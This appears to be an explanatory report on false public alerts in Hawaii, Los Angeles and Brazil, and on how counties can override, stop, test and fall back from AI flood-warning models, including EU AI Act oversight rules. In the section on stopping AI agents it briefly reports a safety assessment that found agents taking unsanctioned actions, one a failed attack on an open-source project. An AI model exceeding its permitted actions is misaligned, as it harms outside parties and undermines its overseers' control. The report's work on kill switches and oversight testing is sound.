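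On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. According to the FCC's preliminary findings, presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a shift change by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing only that sentence and believing the threat was real, but the FCC could not interview the officer to test this. Colleagues in the room understood that it was an exercise.

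The officer chose the live alert from a menu that also listed test alerts. The software then asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It asked the same question before tests, and it did not show the text again. Nobody else had to agree. The alert went out at 8:07 a.m., two minutes after the drill began, and the correction took 38 minutes:

| Time | What happened | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
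| 8:07–8:08 | The officer's own phone sounded, the first sign in the room that the alert was live | 1 |
| 8:08–8:27 | Staff told officials, police and broadcasters, cancelled retransmission and posted on social media | 19 |
| 8:27–8:31 | Staff discussed a corrective alert, chose its official category and checked it with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 4 |
| 8:31–8:45 | A manager wrote the correction and the agency sent it to phones, televisions and radios | 14 |

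Almost all of the delay came after officials knew the alert was false. By 8:09 the agency's director had told the governor so, and the US military already knew there was no missile. But the agency had never planned for a false alert and had no procedure or prewritten correction. With a template and a rule to send it before phoning anyone, it could probably have corrected the alert within a few minutes.

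The cancellation at 8:12 did not send an "all clear". The first public correction appeared on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, where only people who were looking would have seen it. Some residents who phoned the agency couldn't get through because too many people were calling. The governor shared the correction at 8:24 and said he couldn't do it sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password.

The agency has since written a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. In Skitka's flight simulator, two-person crews made no fewer errors than people working alone, but the Hawaii rule would probably have worked that morning because the other officers had heard the word "exercise". The FCC's final report blamed human error and inadequate safeguards and made about a dozen recommendations, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile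 Alert*. Other agencies could still be unprepared to correct a false alert. In 2020 Ontario's government took 108 minutes to send a correction after a false alert about a nuclear power plant, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills. It went to nearly 10 million people in the county and some in neighboring counties, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

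*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that staff had selected the right area, but software from Genasys, Los Angeles County's supplier, failed to pass the area's outline to the national alerting system and didn't warn staff that the outline was missing or that the alert would go to the whole county. Genasys attributes the missing outline to a network disruption. The county said it knew of no obvious sign of the problem on the screen, so even a careful reviewer would probably have approved the alert. To catch such an error, a preview has to show the alert as the alerting system will deliver it, rather than as the officer drew it. Genasys couldn't reproduce the fault, but its software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county.

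Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, which was faster than in Hawaii. But the cancellation presumably also stopped the warning from reaching any phones near the fire that had not yet received it.

FOX 11's *Emergency Alert sent in error to all LA County residents* reported that the correction began "Disregard last EVACUATION WARNING" and said the warning was for the Kenneth Fire. The word "last" was risky because the county sent dozens of alerts during that month's fires. A resident whose most recent alert was a genuine one about another fire might have disregarded it. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates, so a correction can identify the message it withdraws.

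Over the following days, phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active. In messages obtained by ABC News, the county said that its staff had no alerts active, to try to control the error, and that nothing had worked. In its April 2025 letter, the county passed on federal partners' early explanation that cell towers were sending stored messages as their power returned. Garcia's report the following month rejected the claim that towers had been down, and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers. In April, the FCC had already identified a possible source of some duplicates. Phone companies number alerts differently, and one uses different numbers on each generation of its network, so a phone that switches networks may treat an old alert as new. The FCC has proposed a universal identifier. Until phones can reliably recognize repeats,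 a false warning could arrive again after it has been corrected.

The cause of the original error also remains uncertain. Garcia's report suggested that the county's independent review of the fires examine Genasys's explanation, but the review omitted the false alert. One official said the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

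In both cases, staff knew within minutes that the alert was wrong. They would probably take longer to recognize a false AI flood alert, because the river might still rise.

### When the override is wrong

A person can also block a correct warning. In the county's cost example, evacuating has the lower expected cost when the chance of flooding is above 10%, so the officer should block an alert only if her evidence brings the chance below that. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probability is p, the evidence must be more than 9p/(1 − p) times as likely when no flood is coming as when one is. That threshold is 13.5 times for an alert at 60% and 81 times for one at 90%.

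Evidence can sound convincing and still be far too weak to justify withholding an alert. Suppose someone at the riverbank phones her at 10 p.m. to say that the water is a meter below the top of the embankment. Past records show that the river was still that low four hours before half of all floods, and on 95% of nights without one. Such a call is therefore only 1.9 times as likely when no flood is coming as when one is. It lowers the chance of a flood from 60% to 44%, so she should still send the alert. If she learns instead that the forecast used readings from a jammed gauge, the 60% is meaningless and she needs the forecast rerun.

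Adding a warning takes less evidence than removing one. To raise the chance of a flood from 2% to 10%, a report needs to be about 5.4 times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't. This supports the rule that let the officer add a street on her own but not remove one.

It also affects how the county should judge her record. Blocking alerts pays for itself only if at least nine in ten of them were false, while adding warnings pays for itself if one in ten proves necessary. An officer who blocks ten alerts and is right about eight costs the county $1,000,000 overall, while one who adds ten warnings and is right about only two saves it the same amount.

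There seems to be little published data on how often overrides improve real AI-generated flood alerts or damage maps. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice, but the participants could not phone anyone at a riverbank to check. An agency can work out its own rate from its logs. Overrides of flood alerts are fairly easy to score because the officer's decision doesn't affect whether the river rises. For a damage map, someone has to visit the building. A single county would also wait years for a useful answer, since an officer who tossed a coin would be right on at least six of ten overrides about 38% of the time. Counties that use the same model could pool their logs.

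Recalls can be wrong for the same reasons. If the water hasn't arrived by 2:15 a.m., the officer can't yet tell whether the alarm was false or the flood is late. If she cancels the warning, residents may go home and be back in bed when the river floods at 3 a.m. Unless she has evidence that the forecast was wrong, she should leave the warning in force and send an update with a later arrival time.

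## How a kill switch works, and what takes over

Suppose the county's weather radar develops a fault and shows heavy rain over dry hills. The flood model will produce another wrong map every 15 minutes. An officer who overrides them one by one will eventually let one through, so she needs a kill switch instead.

The emergency button on a factory saw puts it in what engineers call a safe state, because a stopped blade is unlikely to hurt anyone. A warning system has no safe state. A faulty one may send false alerts, but if it is off, residents may take the lack of alerts to mean there is no danger. The county therefore has to decide what will replace the model before it can safely turn the model off.

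### The parts of a switch

The county might specify its switch like this:

| Part | The county's choice |
|---|---|
| Trip condition | Radar shows more than three times the rain that the gauges record, for 30 minutes, or staff trace two wrong alerts to the same fault |
| Who or what may trip it | Software, on the radar test; the duty officer, for 15 minutes; the director or her deputy, for longer |
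| Scope | Alerts for the valleys that the faulty radar covers |
| State left behind | No new alerts from the model, unsent drafts on hold, earlier warnings still in force, and the web map marked "suspended at 9:15 p.m." |
| Fallback | Alerts based on upstream gauges, which the duty officer sends from templates |
| Restart | The hydrologist has found and fixed the cause, and the deputy has approved the test results |

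Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it. More false alerts may go out while an officer waits for permission, so the county allows her to pause the model for one run while she phones the deputy. This also makes the switch attractive to intruders, who could use it to silence the county's warnings just before a flood. The software should therefore notify the director whenever someone uses the switch.

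Stopping only part of a feed interrupts fewer alerts. If one radar is at fault, valleys that a different radar covers can keep their alerts. But staff often don't know the cause at first, and it may then be safer to stop the whole feed and restore each part once they have ruled it out as the source of the fault.

A model's output remains after the model stops. Draft alerts may still be in a queue and could go out hours later, when the system restarts, unless someone deletes them. The website may keep showing the last map, which looks current because nothing on it has changed. Warnings of real floods have to stay in force, so the switch should not cancel every active alert.

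### What gets out before the stop

A faulty feed keeps sending alerts until staff notice the fault and stop the feed. If it sends 40 alerts a minute, and staff notice the fault after 10 minutes and stop the feed 5 minutes later, 600 alerts will have gone out. The kill switch doesn't recall them, so staff still have to send corrections.

A faster switch shortens only t₂, the time to stop the feed. Cutting it from five minutes to one would prevent 160 of the 600 alerts. If staff trusted the alerts for an hour before noticing the fault, 2,400 would go out even if the switch worked instantly. A kill switch can limit the spread of a fault only after someone notices it, which automation bias can prevent.

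In June 2026, Brazil's government took its national phone-alert system, Defesa Civil Alerta, offline after an intruder sent false alerts. Officials would have to stop false alerts from an AI model in much the same way. Some of the intruder's messages contained the word "misantropia" (hatred of humanity), and others announced an alien attack. Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026) reported that the first went to Rio de Janeiro at 11:41 p.m. on Friday 19 June and the second to Curitiba at 11:45. The rest followed between 1:20 and 1:23 a.m., apparently through the login of a second civil defense agent. The government shut down the platform at 1:30, according to its *Nota oficial* (2026).

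The Record reported preliminary findings of ten alerts in total. If that count is right, a shutdown at midnight would have prevented eight of them. The actual shutdown came seven minutes after the last alert and may have prevented none, although nobody could have known at 1:30 that the intruder had finished. Paraná, the state whose capital is Curitiba, told the national authorities that it had not sent the alert, but the published accounts don't record when it did so, so it is unclear how much of the 109 minutes officials spent noticing the intrusion and how much stopping it.

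### Manual and automatic trips

Before stopping a system, a person can consider unexpected evidence, such as a phone call about a broken radar. But she may be asleep, or afraid of being blamed for silencing a correct warning. Software can react within a second, but only to conditions its designers thought of.

Stock trading has clear numerical examples of automatic trips. In the days before 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, old code on the eighth sent orders repeatedly because it didn't register that earlier ones had been filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

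Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop them. The account ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. At a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning an error, but did not act on them. When they tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old code there as well. Reverting to an earlier version is a common fallback, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

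Brokers already had a legal duty to block orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. After Knight's losses, exchanges added kill switches. The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.19 lets a firm set a maximum dollar amount for a day's purchases and sales. The firm chooses whether reaching the limit triggers only a notification, blocks new orders, or also cancels open orders. After an automatic block, the exchange accepts new orders only with the consent of the firm and, in some cases, of the company that clears its trades.

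An alert feed could have a similar limit. If it normally sends two alerts a minute, software could stop it once it sends 20 in any five minutes. The fault in the earlier example, at 40 alerts a minute, would reach that limit in 30 seconds, so 20 alerts would go out instead of 600.

However, a real disaster can also produce a sudden rush of alerts. Suppose faults exceed the limit once a year and a real storm does so once every five years. Five of every six trips would then be correct, but the other would stop the county's alerts during the worst storm in years. The system could instead hold the alerts for five minutes and call the duty officer, with a rule for what happens if she doesn't answer. It could also check the rain gauges, which would normally show heavy rain in a real storm but not during a radar fault.

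A limit on the number of alerts can't catch a model that wrongly sends none. To detect this failure, the software could run a recorded flood through a separate copy of the feed every hour and call the officer if no draft alert appears. This would catch a crashed program or a broken connection, but not a model that misses a new flood despite recognizing past ones.

### Two false earthquake alarms

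Google's Android earthquake alerts use people's phones as sensors. A stationary phone sends a signal to Google's server when the phone's motion sensor registers what may be an earthquake's first waves (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). The server compares signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's location and size, and warns people farther away. Waiting for more data would improve the estimate but leave people less time to take cover.

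At about 2:20 a.m. on 14 February 2025, the system warned phones in the states of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro of an earthquake that did not happen. According to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025), it sent two alerts, both for a spot in the sea 55 kilometers from Ubatuba. Brazil's seismographic network, which can register tremors below magnitude 2, had recorded nothing there.

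In a statement that Brasil de Fato (2025) printed in full, Google said that the system had detected signals from phones near the coast. Google said it had "promptly" disabled the alerts in Brazil and was investigating, and it apologized. The statement didn't include how long the shutdown took or the conditions for turning the alerts back on. Sergio Fontes, who coordinates the seismographic network, suspected that Google had not calibrated the system properly for Brazil. Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, opened a case.

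Before this, the system had sent few false alerts. Live Science reported only three out of 1,279 up to March 2024. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. But strong earthquakes are rare in Brazil, so false alarms there could still outnumber real ones. For the same reason, switching the alerts off in Brazil removed little protection.

Aderson Nascimento, vice-president of the Brazilian Geophysical Society, told Brasil de Fato that a human should review earthquake alerts based on phone signals. But a review would use up the few seconds of warning the alerts provide. Software could compare the phone signals with readings from nearby seismometers more quickly, at least where there are enough seismometers.

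ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, does use seismometers, but it made a similar error. At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. Fang (2025) reported that the alert reached people in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away.

USGS (2026), an agency update based on a preliminary analysis, attributes the error to readings from five stations. Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers. The fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

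ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). That rule protects much less when one communications fault can affect three stations, because one more bad reading could then meet it. Requiring stations with separate communication links would strengthen the rule, although it might delay alerts where there are few stations.

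Staff on round-the-clock watch checked the data after the alert went out and judged the alert false. Fang reported that the agency canceled it several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* put the delay at roughly an hour. Even a cancellation within minutes came too late to stop people from taking cover. Members of Congress wrote to the agency that the false alert had confused emergency managers as well as the public (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

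The agency's account mentions no suspension of ShakeAlert, and there were good reasons to keep it running. The Washington Times (2025) cited a count by MyShake, an app that delivers the alerts, showing that this was the first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019. At that average rate, a shutdown lasting until the agency's update 40 days later would have blocked about three real alerts. The agency could instead have ignored only the data arriving through Reno until the link was working.

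In January 2026 the agency was still working on changes to how its software recognizes false triggers. That June, ShakeAlert overestimated a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and warned people in Reno, more than 180 miles away. Because this error wasn't a false trigger, it doesn't show whether the changes had worked. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*).

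### Stopping an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, such as collecting data, writing a message and sending it. The Chinese platform that texted residents about a rainstorm nobody had verified worked roughly this way. Turning off the language model inside such a system may not stop it, because messages already scheduled can still go out and other programs may still have its passwords.

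The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. It recommends that organizations keep an emergency shutdown so they can quickly stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. It also advises them to work out in advance how an agent might fail, restrict what it can reach, and keep logs that tie each action to a particular system or user. The advice followed a government-backed safety assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned actions that involved real people or organizations. The most serious was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project.

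Formal guidance will replace the NCSC's current advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The current advice is aimed mainly at organizations that build environments for agents, DIGIT reports, so a county that buys a finished alerting product would have to ask its supplier how the shutdown works. Earlier NCSC guidance, from May 2026, called on organizations to decide before deployment who can stop a system if something goes wrong.

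For alerts, the switch is probably most useful in the channel that sends them. If the county's gateway to the phone companies blocks messages from the agent's account, the agent can keep drafting warnings but can't deliver them. After the false alerts in June, Brazil's government similarly suspended the accounts involved and blocked outside access to the interface that distributes public alerts.

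### When silence looks like safety

Brazil's shutdown stopped genuine alerts too. Defesa Civil Alerta had sent more than 4,000 since 2024, according to a minister quoted in JC's *Defesa Civil Alerta já emitiu mais de 4 mil avisos desde 2024* (2026), an average of about five a day. A resident who expects a loud alarm before a flood may be less likely to check the river when her phone is silent, so if nobody tells her the system is off, she may be less safe than before it existed.

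By Sunday 21 June the platform was running again in a reduced form. Only the national disaster center in Brasília could send alerts, and states had to ask it to do so. This kept the intruder out while preserving some phone alerts, but it didn't work well everywhere. *Em meio a fortes chuvas, Defesa Civil de SP diz que alerta* (2026) reports that when heavy rain hit São Paulo on 23 and 24 June, the state's civil defense agency said its phone alerts were still suspended. The agency relied mainly on social media instead. The state capital received 76 millimeters of rain in 24 hours, and the town of Cerquilho received 105.

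Rio Grande do Sul also lost its text messages and phone alarms. Its civil defense coordinator told GZH (*Alerta falso da Defesa Civil afeta o RS*, 2026) that the state would use the press, its regional and municipal offices, and social media accounts with more than 700,000 followers. Those channels work for people who are awake and looking at them, but a social media post can't wake someone at 3 a.m. the way an alarm that sounds on a silenced phone can.

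On Sunday 28 June, people in Foz do Iguaçu, in Paraná, received a storm warning 40 minutes late, after the heavy rain had passed. Jandaia Online's *Defesa Civil do PR perde autonomia para emitir alertas após ataque hacker* attributes the delay to the new procedure of going through Brasília. A 40-minute delay would make a warning too late for the county's side valley, but not for its main river.

A clearly marked suspension can prevent some of this harm. The notice can give residents something to watch for: "Automatic flood alerts for Mill Valley stopped at 9:15 p.m. The valley may still flood. If the stream reaches the footbridge, go uphill." The notice has to reach both the public and the duty officers' screens, so the county has to send it through a channel that still works. On a map, the affected valleys need hatching or a label.

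### Choosing a fallback

The county can use its costs, $100,000 for an evacuation and $1,000,000 for a flood without one, to work out when stopping the model is better than keeping it running. Suppose that during one storm the faulty model would send 30 alerts, each for a different neighborhood. Five would be for real floods, and the model would miss no others. The county could replace the model with alerts based on gauges alone, which would catch three of the five floods and raise four false alarms. Or it could keep the model and have an officer approve each alert. In the table, she stops 15 of the 25 false alerts and no true ones.

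| Choice | Evacuations | Floods without a warning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | 30 | 0 | $3,000,000 |
| Stop it, with no fallback | 0 | 5 | $5,000,000 |
| Stop it and use the gauges | 7 | 2 | $2,700,000 |
| Approve each alert by hand | 15 | 0 | $1,500,000 |

Shutting off the model with no fallback is the worst choice here, even though five-sixths of its alerts are false. It would be better than leaving the model running only if fewer than one alert in ten were right. If an intruder is sending alerts about aliens, none of them are right, so officials should stop them at once.

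Approval by hand looks best, but it depends on the officer. If she wrongly blocked two of the five true alerts, the cost would rise to $3,300,000, more than if the county had left the model alone. She would also need time to check 30 alerts in one storm. The table leaves out the trust residents might lose after 25 needless evacuations. Including it would make the faulty model look worse.

A fallback also has to work without the part that failed. A conventional river forecast won't help if it uses the same faulty radar, and a duty officer can't send her own alerts if the intruder controls the sending platform. The county could keep one fallback for a bad forecast, such as gauge readings, and another for a broken channel, such as sirens or police cars with loudspeakers.

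In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj argues that off switches don't work in practice unless people have backups, because the economic pressure to keep a system running is too strong. An emergency director faces similar pressure. If her county has let its hydrologists go since buying the model, turning it off in a storm leaves her with nothing to replace it, and she may persuade herself that the fault is minor.

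The two shutdowns in Brazil show that people sometimes turn a system off without an equally good replacement. The fault was obvious in both cases, and Google gave up little by turning off earthquake alerts in a country with few strong earthquakes. The objection is more convincing for a flood model that is right half the time during a real flood, because the fault is harder to recognize and the loss from stopping the model is much greater.

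The best reply is to build the backup first, as Maharaj recommends. The county can keep a hydrologist on call, print the gauge levels at which each valley should evacuate, and rehearse switching to the backup. An automatic cutoff can also stop the model before anyone has time to argue for keeping it on, though officials may disable the cutoff if they find its shutdowns too costly. A backup costs money every year and may go unused in most years, so a county that bought the model to save on staff will be tempted to cut it.

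### Turning it back on

Operators deciding when to restart must weigh the risk of more false alerts against a longer gap in warnings. Brasil 247's *Governo confirma invasão e suspende sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil* reported that Brazil's ministry promised to restore its platform as quickly as possible once "all security conditions" were met. Days later there was still no date for the states' return to the platform, according to Correio Braziliense's *Após ataque, Defesa Civil restringe sistema de alerta aos estados* (2026). Officials were reasonable not to set a deadline while they didn't know how the intruder had got in. But a published list of the conditions would have helped states judge how long they might need their other channels.

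The county could first run the repaired model without sending its alerts, and compare them with what the gauges and patrols report. This catches obvious faults but can't show that a rare one is fixed. If none of the n alerts in a trial is false, the county can be about 95% confident that the model's false-alert rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 alerts in a row without a false one, or ten years for a model that produces 30 alerts a year.

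Replaying recorded data is much faster. The developers can feed the repaired model the radar images that caused the fault and check that it no longer maps a flood. The US Geological Survey could do the same with the false readings from Nevada. Both would also need to replay data from real floods or earthquakes, because a filter strict enough to reject every false signal might also block or delay a genuine warning.

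## What the EU AI Act requires, and how human control is tested

Replaying recorded data can show that a repaired model no longer makes a particular mistake, but not whether the duty officer would notice the next one or could stop the model in time. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the suppliers of some AI systems to enable people to do both. But it doesn't cover most flood maps and early-warning models, and its article on human oversight doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

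### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
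- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the agency that uses the system) to carry out. The five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so different systems may need different controls.

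Article 14 describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases this as overtrust in AI outputs. Both descriptions fit commission errors better than omission errors. An officer who doesn't check the gauge because no alert arrived is relying on the absence of an output, and a provider that thought only about wrong alerts could overlook this kind of error. The duty to enable monitoring for faults should still cover a system that fails to issue an alert when it should.

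Awareness alone is weak protection, since students in Skitka's flight simulator still made many errors after a lesson about those errors. A provider could put a page about automation bias in the manual and argue that it had met this part of the article. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organizations must now support staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it, and don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

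A stop control can't put a warning system in a safe state unless something else takes over the warnings, and Article 14 doesn't mention a fallback.

### Which maps and alerts it covers

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, decide who gets help first, or triage emergency patients. According to the Act's introductory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such systems make decisions when lives, health and property are at stake.

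General early-warning and mapping tools are mostly outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, describes which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission's *Essential Services* contains the examples for emergency services. A wildfire system is high-risk if it predicts how a fire will develop and then dispatches crews or clearly recommends where to send them, even when staff make the final decision. Tools that identify flood-prone regions, model how a wildfire might spread or monitor the weather are outside point 5(d). Similarly, software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue is high-risk, while software that only transcribes calls is not.

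If the county with the town bridge were in Europe, Article 14 would therefore probably not cover its flood map and text alerts. It would cover them if the software also ranked the flooded streets for rescue crews. Yet an incident commander can use an ordinary flood map to decide where to send his only boat, and an error in the map would then misdirect the boat just as a ranking error would. Because the classification depends on the intended use, a supplier that sells the map for general awareness may not have to provide him with any of the controls Article 14 requires.

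SAPEA is inconsistent on this point. It notes that Annex III covers general early-warning tools only if they directly affect dispatch or public benefits. But it also describes a company that analyzed satellite and sensor data for early warning and damage assessment during the 2021 floods in Germany, and concludes that the company would have to meet the high-risk requirements today. The Commission's later examples suggest that it would not, unless its output determined where emergency crews went. These examples are part of a non-binding draft and may still change. The final version should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

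Some flood systems could also be high-risk because they are safety components of critical infrastructure, such as a model that opens the gates of a drinking-water reservoir. But the Act exempts systems that a member state uses for military or national security purposes. SAPEA warns that a government could handle a terrorist attack or a chemical incident under that exemption, in which case the Act would not cover its AI tools.

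A chatbot's picture of a hurricane is not high-risk, but a separate rule requires providers of image generators to mark their images as AI-generated. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Software can read the mark, but a resident looking at the picture may never see it. A resident who did see it would learn how the picture was made, but not whether it showed the storm in the right place.

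### Does Article 14 ban fully automatic systems?

Article 14 of the Act does not prohibit human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, although SAPEA states that the Act "explicitly prohibits" them. The article also has no general requirement that a person approve each decision. It requires oversight to match the system's "level of autonomy", which implies that some high-risk systems act on their own to some extent.

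When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the article explicitly bars the deployer from acting until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't require similar approval for emergency dispatch, so a dispatch system could send a fire engine automatically while a dispatcher watched and could call it back.

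SAPEA is right that Article 14 excludes a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee. But its summary of the duty, that operators must be able to monitor, understand and intervene, is closer to the text than its claim of a ban. The hard cases are systems that act faster than anyone can react. A dispatcher can turn an ambulance around by radio, but the ten minutes it spent driving the wrong way are lost. Whether such a late reversal counts as effective oversight depends on how regulators and courts interpret "appropriate and proportionate".

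A different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. SAPEA considers this right highly relevant to the distribution of aid.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The European Union said the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The Commission's online edition of the Act was still the July version in late October 2026.

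The rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers every unit of a model, including those sold after the new date. In 2028, a city could therefore buy a dispatch system that first went on sale in 2027 and wait until August 2030 for the controls that Article 14 requires. An agency that wants the controls sooner can require them in the purchase contract, along with tests that the system and its staff must pass.

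### From legal duties to tests

SAPEA compared the Act's high-risk requirements with AI tools that agencies use or are trying out in crises, such as damage assessment from satellite images and evacuation planning. It concluded that human-in-the-loop control is "not consistently implemented or tested under stress". Its table also lists a lack of monitoring after deployment and the absence, for most tools, of the formal assessment the Act requires of high-risk systems before sale. The table includes no individual tools or test results, so it is an expert judgment rather than a measured failure rate. Many of the tools may also not count as high-risk, and then the law won't require anyone to fix these shortcomings.

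SAPEA recommends stress tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It doesn't set out a program for testing the people in control. An agency could build one from five tests:

| What people need to be able to do | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Know the system's limits and recognize its faults | Parallel running without effect | The model's error rate, by type of error |
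| Resist automation bias | Seeded errors in realistic maps | Share of seeded errors caught, and share of correct outputs wrongly rejected |
| Override or reverse an output | Timed override and recall drills | Time to override, and time to recall |
| Stop the system | Live shutdown | Time to stop |
| Work without it | A shift without the AI | Performance on the fallback: timely, missed and false warnings |

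The first four tests correspond to abilities listed in Article 14. The last goes further, because the article doesn't require a fallback.

In **parallel running**, the county runs the model for one flood season but doesn't show its maps to the duty officers, who continue to work from gauges and phone calls. Hydrologists later compare the maps and the officers' judgments with what the river did. The comparison gives the model's error rate on this river, a collection of its real mistakes, and the officers' error rate without advice, which the county needs as a baseline for measuring overreliance. One season may include only a flood or two, so the county should add recordings of past floods.

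A **seeded error** is a known mistake inserted into a test to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose the county takes 600 correct maps from recorded storms and alters 60 of them. The alterations should resemble mistakes the model makes or plausibly could make. Testers might remove a flooded street beside the river, feed in readings from a jammed gauge or put today's date on a map of last winter's flood. A misspelled town name would test the officer's proofreading instead of her judgment of the hazard. About half the errors should be missing floods, because these are harder to notice than false ones.

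Each error also needs contrary evidence that the officer can find in time, such as a gauge reading on another screen. Without such evidence, missing the error is not automation bias. To test her under stress, the county has to give her the deadlines and phone calls of a real storm. Other officers should judge the same streets without the map, so that the county can subtract the mistakes people would have made anyway.

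**Timed drills.** A tester phones the officer, playing a foreman who reports that a floodgate is missing, and starts a clock. The clock should run until the corrected alert arrives on a test phone, not just until the officer presses the button. The county should report how many drills met the deadline, because an average can mislead. In the county's side valley, where an override has to take effect within 30 minutes, ten drills could average 20 minutes even if two took 40.

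A drill for recalling a wrong map needs participants who have already received it. Testers can post an outdated map in the rescue crews' group chat, clearly marked inside the file as an exercise, and count how many members learn that it has been withdrawn, and how soon. The drill should include writing the correction, because writing one added to the delay after Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018.

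**A live shutdown** uses the real switch on the real system, on a dry day and with staff already in place to run the fallback. It can reveal problems that a simulator would miss, such as the deputy's password having expired, the queue continuing to send drafts or the website still showing the last map. At least one shutdown should take place at 3 a.m., when the director is asleep. Testers block the public channels, introduce a visible fault, and record when someone notices it and when the last output leaves the system.

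**A shift without the AI.** Staff spend a whole shift issuing practice warnings for a recorded storm, using gauges, printed evacuation levels and the telephone. The model runs where staff can't see it, and the county scores both staff and model against what the river did. The test should include people who joined after the county bought the model, since they may never have worked without it. If a real outage could last three days, an eight-hour shift is too short because it leaves out handovers and tired staff. SAPEA cites research on crisis information systems that stresses the need for analogue fallbacks, which work when computers or networks fail.

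The result also matters for decisions about the kill switch. In its earlier comparison, the county assumed that gauges alone would catch three floods in five, and this test measures the actual share. If the score falls from year to year while the gauges stay the same, staff are probably losing the skills they need to work without the model, and turning it off is becoming more dangerous.

### What the scores mean

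The share of errors caught means little without the share of correct outputs rejected, because an officer who rejected every map would catch every error. Suppose two officers review the same 600 maps:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught, out of 60 | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| Correct maps rejected, out of 540 | 135 (25%) | 27 (5%) |

Because errors are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, Officer A is not necessarily safer than Officer B. If the model is wrong on 20 maps in 1,000, Officer A will catch 18 of them and reject 245 correct maps, while Officer B will catch 14 and reject 49. Officer A therefore rejects 49 more correct maps for each extra error she catches. That is worthwhile if the hydrologist spends two minutes rechecking each rejected map, but terrible if a rejection leaves residents without a warning.

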